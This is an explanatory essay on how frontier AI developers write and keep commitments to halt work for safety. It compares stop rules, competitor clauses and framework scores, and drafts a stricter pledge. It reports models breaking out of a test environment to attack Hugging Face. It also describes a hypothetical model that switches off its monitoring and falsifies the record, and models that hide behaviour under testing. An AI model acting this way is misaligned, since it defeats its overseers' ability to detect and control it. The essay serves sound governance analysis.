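# How an AI developer can commit to putting safety before its mission, and how to tell whether it does

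## When safety and the mission conflict

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each has a publicly stated mission besides profit, which is roughly to make sure that advanced AI turns out well for humanity. Both also warn that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and both have at some point named circumstances in which they would stand aside or stop. Safety and the mission are usually compatible, since a model that misbehaves is not much use. They conflict when continuing is dangerous but stopping seems to defeat the company's purpose.

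### Where a developer can stop

Work on a new model starts with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that this can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. In the next stage, fine-tuning, human experts score the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the answers that score well. Company staff and outside groups then test the model for dangerous behaviour. The company next uses the model on its own projects, which is called internal deployment, and finally releases it to customers.

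A halt has different effects at each of these points. Before pre-training, there is no new model to steal or lose control of, but the developer has to judge the danger from older models. After training, it has test results, but it also has finished weights, the numbers that determine how the model operates, which a thief could copy. Internal deployment carries its own risk because models now do part of the research that produces their successors. If models begin to build more capable models, which in turn build theirs, a process called recursive self-improvement, the developer may lose the time it needs to check each generation.

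Withholding release is the halt that outsiders notice most, but it leaves much of the danger in place. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that, by OpenAI's own account, two of its models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had to be involved. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded in the same article that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In November 2026, Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model and also held back the general release of some new ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

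### What the developers say they are for

OpenAI's 2018 Charter states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. Two of the Charter's commitments are in tension. OpenAI held that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. But it also promised to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise made sense because OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled even if it only helped someone else achieve it.

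OpenAI's current principles, issued in April 2026, no longer include that promise, according to Euronews (2026). A change to OpenAI's mission statement drew more headlines. US non-profits must describe their mission in an annual tax return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. In the early versions, OpenAI said it aimed to help the world build safe AI technology, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2022 it added the word "safely", making its aim AI "that safely benefits humanity". For 2024 it cut nearly the whole text, including "safely". *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, by the management professor Alnoor Ebrahim, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) both connect the word's removal with OpenAI's turn from non-profit to profit-seeking business.

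OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which its chief executive Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, confirms the report. It gives the mission in one sentence, which is to ensure "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It is hard to conclude much from this alone, because the sentence is the Charter's own mission statement, which never contained "safely", and elsewhere in the return OpenAI still describes its work as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The loss of the promise to step aside matters more, because that promise bound the company to do something.

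Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to the certificates of incorporation quoted in Willison (2026). *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, explains the company's reasoning more fully. Anthropic admits there that the technology it is building may be among the most dangerous in history, and calls building it "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. Commercial success is part of the plan because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

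The technical half of the argument dates from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which held that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that if large models did prove very dangerous, nobody could show this convincingly without having one. Anthropic acknowledged that this created a difficult trade-off, since safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

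Amodei returned to that possibility in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition concerns whether safe AI is possible at all, and a developer could fail safety tests on one or several models and still believe that it is. In 2023 Anthropic had put the burden of proof on the other side, saying that it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

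### Three different conflicts

People who say that a lab has "put the mission before safety", or the reverse, may have any of three conflicts in mind.

One conflict is between safety and revenue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic told investors before its share listing in November 2026 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also relays Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Employees at several frontier companies fear that executives will choose profit over safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which relays reporting by the news site Axios. On paper, however, this conflict is easy to resolve, because a company whose mission ranks above profit already knows which should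 give way. OpenAI once capped its shareholders' returns, partly so that it would have no incentive to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous, as it explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

Safety can also conflict with the benefits that the mission promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, people will die because of each month of delay. A cure that comes six weeks late is a terrible loss to those who die in the meantime, but it does come, whereas the harm that safety measures are meant to prevent may be permanent. Anthropic's constitution holds that humanity need not get everything right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". The developer therefore has to weigh the lives lost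 to a delay against how much the delay reduces risk, though estimates of both are very uncertain. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to work on making models behave as intended.

The third conflict is between safety now and safety later. A developer may believe that its model is too dangerous to continue with, but also that if it stops, a less careful developer will take the lead and build a more dangerous one. It can then argue for continuing on the grounds of both its mission and safety, even if nobody involved is greedy or indifferent to risk. It can make the same argument about the next model for as long as a less careful rival exists, and the developer itself judges how careful the rival is.

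The other two conflicts become part of this one. Once commercial success is part of the safety plan, lost revenue counts as lost influence over how AI develops, and a question that seemed settled reopens. The newsletter writer thezvi finds this reasoning in Anthropic's prospectus for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads Anthropic as claiming that most forms of slowing down are useful only if they cover the whole industry, and that its business would lose to rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement.

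### When the conflict cannot be reconciled

Safety and the mission conflict irreconcilably when the developer has no option that serves both. If an available safeguard, a redesign of the model, or a delay short enough to keep the mission on course would serve both, the conflict is only apparent, even if that option is expensive.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished training a model. Before staff may use it, testers put it in a simulated company network, and in 4 out of 100 runs it switches off the monitoring software and falsifies the record of doing so. A rival with laxer tests is two months behind.

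Suppose the engineers trace the behaviour to a faulty exercise in the last stage of training and can repeat that stage in five weeks. The developer loses more than half its lead and some revenue, but it can still pursue both safety and its mission. If the model misbehaves only when it has access to a network, the developer can offer a version without that access and earn less from it. Neither case is a true conflict between safety and the mission, though it may feel like one at the time. The gaps between real companies leave some room for such remedies, including a six-week delay. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimates that leading US developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

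Now suppose the engineers retrain the model and the behaviour disappears from the tests, but nobody can tell whether the model has stopped doing it or has learned to hide it when tested. Finding out would take new science and perhaps a year or much longer. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, calls this kind of patch, which removes a behaviour without explaining it, "unacceptably perilous" where the possible harm is catastrophic. The developer has no safeguard, redesign or short delay left to try, so it must either stop and let the rival pass or go on with a model it cannot vouch for.

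The argument for continuing depends on whether doing so keeps the rival from releasing its model. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer estimates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe from its own model and 5 percent from the rival's. If the developer stops and the rival continues, the world faces a 5 percent risk. If the developer continues and the rival therefore never releases, the risk is 2 percent, and continuing was the right choice. But if the rival releases anyway, the world faces both risks. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or about 6.9 percent, and stopping would have been safer.

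More generally, let *a* be the risk from the developer's model, *b* the risk from the rival's, and *s* the chance that the rival still releases when the developer has gone on. Going on is safer only if

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *b* < *b*.

With the figures above, *s* must be below about 61 percent. By staying in, the developer must have at least about a 39 percent chance of preventing the rival's model altogether, or must make that model at least about 39 percent less dangerous. If the rival might also slow down once the developer stopped, the required percentage is higher.

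No developer can estimate such quantities to within a few points. The sum is useful because it exposes a gap in the usual form of the argument. Even if the rival is more reckless, the developer's decision to continue has to change what the rival does, and a two-month lead may not change it at all. Saunders warns of a related error, which he calls racing your own shadow, in which a company hurries because it assumes the race is close and never checks. A rival may also be close behind only because it copies the leader, in which case it would not necessarily overtake a leader that stopped.

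### The case against being in the race

Some critics think all this comes too late, because a developer with such a mission should not be racing in the first place. By Saunders's definition, even a well-meaning company is racing if it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it thinks the world will be better off if it wins than if someone else does. Anthropic's calculated bet is at least very close to a decision to race in this sense. Saunders thinks such a decision could be justified, but only after the company has seriously tried alternatives, such as negotiating or competing on reliability instead of capability. He saw no serious attempt to meet that standard while he was at OpenAI, and he thought the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a rival was mostly unrealistic.

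Another objection is that each careful company that joins the frontier makes the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless a little truer. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter doubted that the gap had closed, and worried that the two ostensibly safety-minded companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were speeding up the whole field by racing each other. A harsher argument, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum under *What could be more topical on the EAF*, is that Anthropic's leaders have quietly walked back safety commitments, and that staff and recruits should treat it as an ordinary lab racing on capabilities.

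Amodei replies that Anthropic leads its rivals to act more responsibly. In what he calls a Race to the Top, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it and tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become interested in the practice too. In the sum above, this would mean that Anthropic's presence lowers *b*. He concedes that the effect is stronger for whoever leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. His evidence that rivals follow is mostly his own experience of hiring, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed. The strategy may be a good bet, but so far outsiders have mainly Amodei's word for how likely it is to work.

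Saunders asks a lab that is already racing to write down the conditions under which it would stop racing, and to plan what its staff would do then. They would work on making models of a fixed capability more reliable, and stop making them more intelligent. He does not ask the lab to shut down, because he thinks that would be unrealistic and unhelpful.

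## Writing the rule for stopping

A stop rule is a commitment to halt or delay work on a model under stated conditions. Developers usually put such rules in a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of these frameworks as a promise to take certain safety measures once a model crosses a certain threshold. Halting work is the most drastic of those measures.

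The rule has to specify what triggers it, which work stops, who decides, what evidence permits a restart, who may change the rule, and which exceptions apply. If the developer leaves any of these open, it can often continue the work without technically breaking the rule.

### What sets the rule off

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At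 that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

A capability threshold can stop work before anyone is hurt, and a developer can set one years before it has a model that crosses it. Zhang and colleagues say the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define at least one level beyond what current models can do and to estimate when they might pass it. They also describe a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk.

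But the developer chooses the areas, sets the levels and runs the tests. OpenAI's framework lists a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown only as a research topic, and its planned response is to move that topic to the main list. Under one of its two definitions, self-improvement becomes Critical only when a generational leap takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace has been kept up "sustainably for several months". The other definition, a superhuman research agent, should give earlier warning. OpenAI also admits that one round of testing shows only the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

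A developer can instead tie the rule to its safeguards, and stop whenever they are too weak for the model it has. This tracks the danger more closely, since a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a less capable one with none. The hard part is defining "too weak". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of twelve developers gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to trick the model succeed.

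An incident is the easiest trigger to check, because either the model broke out of its test environment or it did not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as one of two developments that had made the risks plainer. But a rule triggered by an incident takes effect only after the incident has happened, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Such a rule also gives staff a reason to classify a serious incident as minor, or not to look for one.

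The strictest rule requires a developer to stop unless it can show that the model is safe enough, so inconclusive tests count against continuing. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its framework, deeper research is one possible response to inconclusive tests, whereas a stricter rule would halt work during that research. Such a rule will produce false alarms, and more of them as models improve and old tests become too easy. A developer tired of false alarms may settle for a test that rules danger out too readily.

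### What work stops

A developer gives up less in a narrow halt, so it is more likely to go through with one. It can, for instance, withhold one model from customers while its researchers keep studying that model's faults. But work can also continue in ways a narrow halt doesn't cover. If the rule names a single model, the developer can train a closely related one, or train a smaller model on the first one's answers. If the rule covers only training, staff can make the finished model more capable by giving it better tools and more time to reason.

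OpenAI's phrase "halt further development" is broad, but it leaves unclear whether staff may keep using the model to write code for its successor. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI also does not address withdrawing a model that customers already have. This matters because a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release.

OpenAI has since described another approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The model stays at its current stage unless someone approves the move, so nobody has to raise an alarm against colleagues who want to continue. However, a model can still become more dangerous within a stage, and the research stage includes training. During research, OpenAI relies on isolating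 and monitoring the model.

### Who decides, and what permits a restart

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of company leaders makes the first judgment and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Stelling and colleagues also quote provisions that let the board reverse a decision and let the leadership decide "without the SAG's participation".

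A company has reason to let its chief executive decide when to stop, since the chief executive can act within hours and everyone in the company will obey. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and the company's competitive position. An independent committee has less to lose from a halt, but it usually learns of a problem from the people it is meant to check. A drafter can soften this trade-off by letting any one of several people call a halt and requiring all of them to agree before it ends.

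Restart conditions are often the loosest part of the rule. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Almost any new safeguard would count as "additional", and only OpenAI can say whether it is confident. But a developer that has just found a problem may not know what will fix it, and may choose the wrong criteria if it sets them too early.

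A developer can still say what kind of evidence it will need before ending a pause. It can require an explanation of what caused the behaviour, and tests that the engineers did not use while correcting it. Otherwise the engineers may retrain the model until it passes the test it failed, and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. A fixed restart date is simpler and makes a pause easier to announce, but the pause ends on that date even if nobody has solved the problem.

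### Changing the rule

A developer that can rewrite its rule at any time can avoid stopping without breaking the rule. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it was likely to rewrite the strictest part of its rule at about the time it first needed that part. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

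It is reasonable to let developers revise their thresholds, because the science of testing models is young and a threshold that looked sensible one year may turn out to measure the wrong thing the next. But outsiders can't always tell whether a developer is correcting a mistake or weakening a rule that has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues give several examples. Google DeepMind set a threshold at about double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, and later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI, which makes the Grok models, changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments. It had also put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. This didn't break any rule, because xAI had only proposed the thresholds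 in a draft.

A commitment's status can become unclear, as it has with the OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival. The promise was vague from the start, because OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and did not say who would judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI's newer principles omit the promise, but its website still carried the Charter in June 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign concerned with OpenAI's change of corporate structure, lists the promise as surviving that change along with the rest of the Charter. OpenAI may therefore have withdrawn the promise or only stopped mentioning it. Altman (2026) undertook in *Our principles* to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not mention the promise. The closest he came to a stopping rule was to say that he expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work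 with others on serious safety problems before going further. He did not say what would trigger such a period or who would declare one.

A drafter can require the developer to publish each change to the rule with its reasons, and to wait some months before the change takes effect. It helps even more if the drafter keeps models already in training under the old rule when a change weakens it. The developer can then learn from experience, but it cannot relax a threshold to accommodate a model that is about to cross it.

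### The clauses compared

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the broadest of the existing commitments, and it contains no exception for competition. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the strength of the promise depends on the company's own framework. The table compares the Seoul commitment with the OpenAI Charter and four company frameworks. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

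| Commitment | Condition | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first | "stop competing with and start assisting" it | OpenAI did not say who judges which project qualifies |
| Seoul commitment, 2024 | The company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | Not develop or deploy the model | The company sets the thresholds |
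| OpenAI framework, 2025 | A model reaches the Critical level | "halt further development" | OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, and has a competitor clause |
| Google DeepMind framework, version 3.0 | A model reaches a critical capability level | No firm duty to halt; "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" | The company can weigh its risk against that of competitors |
| Meta framework | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and safeguards fail | Stop development | The condition can lapse once another model enables the same scenario |
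| xAI framework, August 2025 | Risks are "material and unjustifiable" | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | "May" imposes no duty |

Unlike the others, the Charter's promise depends on a rival's success rather than on any danger in OpenAI's own model. It would apply when OpenAI was behind, which is when a competitive company is least inclined to stop. OpenAI would also have to forecast the rival's chance of building AGI, although the rival may keep its progress secret.

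### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its rule because of what its rivals do. OpenAI's is the most detailed. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

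The clause can affect the halt as well as the release of a model. OpenAI's halt lasts until the company has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard, so lowering that standard could end the halt sooner.

In its favour, the clause requires an actual event, not just a rumour that a rival is about to do something reckless. But it is hard for one company to confirm what another does in private. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause in 2026 as a choice it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI may hardly ever be able to use the clause if it reads "rigorously confirm" strictly, but a loose reading would let it act on suspicion.

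Other developers build the comparison into the threshold. Meta's condition applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google DeepMind measures some dangers against what "widely available" models can already do. Stelling and colleagues found that its newer framework lets the company cite a model's small added risk, relative to competitors, as a reason to release it. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

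The argument behind all these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little risk to the first. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help with a weapon from one company's model may gain little from a second model with the same abilities. It is much less plausible when the danger is that a model escapes control, because the world then faces the risk from both models.

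Small additions to risk also accumulate. If three developers each release three models a year, and each allows itself to add up to one percentage point to the existing risk of catastrophe with each release, they may together add nine points in a year without any of them breaking its rule. This happens because each measures from a baseline that the others have raised. OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than its rival prevents part of this, since two companies with that duty could not keep weakening their protections in response to each other. A third company without the duty could still lead both to weaken theirs.

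If a drafter wants to take rivals into account, there are broadly three ways to write the rule.

An unconditional rule requires the developer to stop whenever its own model meets the trigger. It is the easiest rule to check because doing so requires no information about other companies. It also suits dangers that come from the model itself. The objection is that a careful developer may be overtaken by a careless one. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

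A developer can also promise to stop only if it is in the lead. The leader has some time to spare, and its stopping delays new capabilities, whereas a developer in second place may delay nothing by stopping. But the promise lapses when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. It also depends on the developer's own estimate of its lead. Amodei thinks leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a company could plausibly tell investors it is ahead, then claim to be level with its rivals when it has to decide whether to stop.

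Finally, a developer can promise to stop if its rivals do the same. No company falls behind the others under such a rule, so those that would refuse to stop alone may be willing to sign it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Developers would agree not to pass a common limit until they had reached "a certain concrete milestone" in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

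Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower values are better. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test. OpenAI's newer models are below 0.8, and the company expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7. A numerical limit is more precise than "meaningful uplift", but it is not hard to get round because, as Pachocki acknowledges, a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no change in its perplexity. Developers also use different test data, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, as InfoCom reports.

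A rule that depends on rivals is also much less likely to produce a halt. Suppose a developer will stop only if three others do. If each of the three independently has a 70 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all three stop is about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If one company refuses, all the others are free to continue. The condition may still be worth accepting if nobody would make a promise without it, but a developer should not describe such a promise as unconditional.

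### How twelve frameworks score

The study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, first published in December 2025 and later revised, is the most systematic comparison of these documents. The researchers assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave lower marks to wording such as "we may consider" than to "we will". One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

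One criterion is whether the developer has a policy to put development on hold if it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs, until it can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. On the researchers' scale, 50 percent means a structured approach with important gaps, and 25 percent means sparse and underdeveloped detail. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, so most of those ten had described a procedure for making the decision without committing to stop.

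Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers calculate that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent overall. It would score only 50 percent on halting.

The frameworks that share a score of 50 percent differ widely. OpenAI's "halt further development" is an instruction, while xAI's "may temporarily fully shut down" leaves xAI free to do nothing. It is odd that the two get the same mark, since the study was designed to penalise discretionary wording. The scores also reflect only what the documents say. A company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper, and a well-worded threshold may still be far too high. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42.

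Several of the frameworks have changed. Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs during the study, and the scores reflect the later versions. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had scored, removing its commitment to pause on its own. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but by August it was rewriting that framework too.

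### Redrafting a weak pledge

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), and they called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. This states a preference but does not say how anyone would know that control was at risk, so a developer could sincerely hold this preference and never stop anything.

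Suppose that the hypothetical developer whose model switched off its monitoring software in 4 out of 100 test runs had turned a similar sentiment into a promise:

> We will pause development of any model that could escape human control until we are confident that it is safe.

The company could keep this promise and change very little. It could argue that the runs were only simulations and do not show that the model "could escape". It could stop training the model but let staff use it, since use is not "development". It could begin work on a successor. The word "we" does not identify who decides, and "confident" requires no evidence. Nothing prevents the company from deleting the sentence the next day, or from announcing that a rival's progress has made the promise obsolete.

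A redraft might read as follows.

1. **Trigger.** We will stop unless our testers show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model disables or deceives its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs. We will also stop if it does so once outside a test.
2. **Scope.** Within 24 hours we will stop training, using and releasing the model, any model derived from it, and any more capable model. We will withdraw it from customers who already have it. Staff may run it only in isolation, to find and correct the fault.
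3. **Decision.** The head of safety and the board's safety committee can each order the stop alone. The chief executive cannot overrule them. If neither acts within three days of a failed test, the stop begins automatically.
4. **Restart.** We will resume only when we can explain the cause in writing, the model passes the test in clause 1 on scenarios that the engineers have not seen, an outside assessor confirms both, and the head of safety and the committee agree.
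5. **Changes.** We will publish any change to this rule, with reasons, 90 days before it takes effect. A weaker rule will not apply to a model whose training has already begun.
6. **Exceptions.** There are none beyond the isolated work in clause 2. The conduct of other developers does not lift the stop.

To satisfy the first clause, the testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The hypothetical model, with 4 failures in 100 runs, does not meet this standard. If the engineers then retrained it and the behaviour vanished for reasons they could not explain, the fourth clause would keep the model on hold, whereas the original pledge would have let the company declare itself confident.

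The redraft has its own weaknesses. A model that can recognise a test may behave well for all 3,000 runs, so the calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The limit may also be too high. A model that interferes with its monitoring once in 2,000 runs would probably pass a large enough test, but at 100,000 tasks a day it would interfere about 50 times a day. The company should therefore set the limit according to how widely it plans to use the model. The rule is also expensive, since one accident with a harmless cause could take several products off the market until the engineers had explained it.

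A company that could not accept the last clause would do better to write a narrow exception than to leave the matter open. The exception could let it resume only if a named rival had released a model that failed the same test, an outside assessor had confirmed this, and resuming would carry less total risk than staying stopped. The company would have to publish its reasoning before resuming, and the exception would lapse if the rival withdrew its model.

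## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A developer can write a stop rule without loopholes and still break it when a model fails its tests. Whether others can rely on the rule depends on what the developer will want to do then, and whether it will be free to do it. A promise is a credible commitment if the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it, or has made itself unable to break it. Economists and social theorists studied such promises for decades before AI developers began to make them.

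### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the basic idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining and deterrence. He argued that weakness can be an advantage, because someone who cannot give way is hard to push. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he reached the idea in graduate school after reading reviews of a book on game theory, and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

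In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would still gain by paying $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, and the seller can work that out.

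The bet works because somebody will collect the money and the penalty outweighs the temptation. A developer that promises to pause usually faces no such penalty. If it breaks the promise, it may lose some trust and some staff, but nobody can collect a penalty unless a contract or a law provides for one.

*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster, takes its main example from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. Elster defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The binding has to work through something in the outside world, so a chief executive's private resolve to be firm would not count. The crew are as important as the rope because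 they cannot hear the song. A developer would likewise need people who can halt the work and who gain nothing from its continuing.

In a later book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that political constitutions, which he had treated as a way for a society to bind itself, often bind other people instead. A company's stop rule can do the same, because the founders who wrote it may have left by the time a model triggers it, and their successors may never have agreed with it.

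### Why a sincere developer may change its mind

Ulysses expects to lose his judgment, but a promise can also fail when the person who made it remains sensible and well meaning. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will build no levees there. If people believe the announcement, they stay away. But if they build anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy, even for a government that meant what it said. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government then puts up the levees.

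Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when its maker adopts it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The official explanation of Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) presents this as a fundamental problem for governments that set taxes or monetary policy one decision at a time. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) stresses how surprising it was that the problem arises even without a greedy despot and even if all the citizens have identical tastes.

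An AI developer is in a similar position because many of the benefits of its promise come early. Researchers take jobs there, customers trust its products, and legislators may put off a law because the companies have said they will stop themselves. By the time a model fails its tests, the developer already has most of these benefits but has yet to bear the losses from stopping. Even if it made the promise in good faith and has learned nothing new since, it may find that breaking the promise now looks like the best choice.

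### A model of the decision

A simple model helps to show what a promise has to overcome. When the trigger comes, suppose the developer weighs four quantities, all in the same arbitrary units:

- *R*, the harm it thinks stopping would avoid
- *P*, the penalty for breaking its promise
- *C*, the cost of the delay
- *M*, the harm it expects if a less careful rival takes the lead

It stops only if

*R* + *P* ≥ *C* + *M*.

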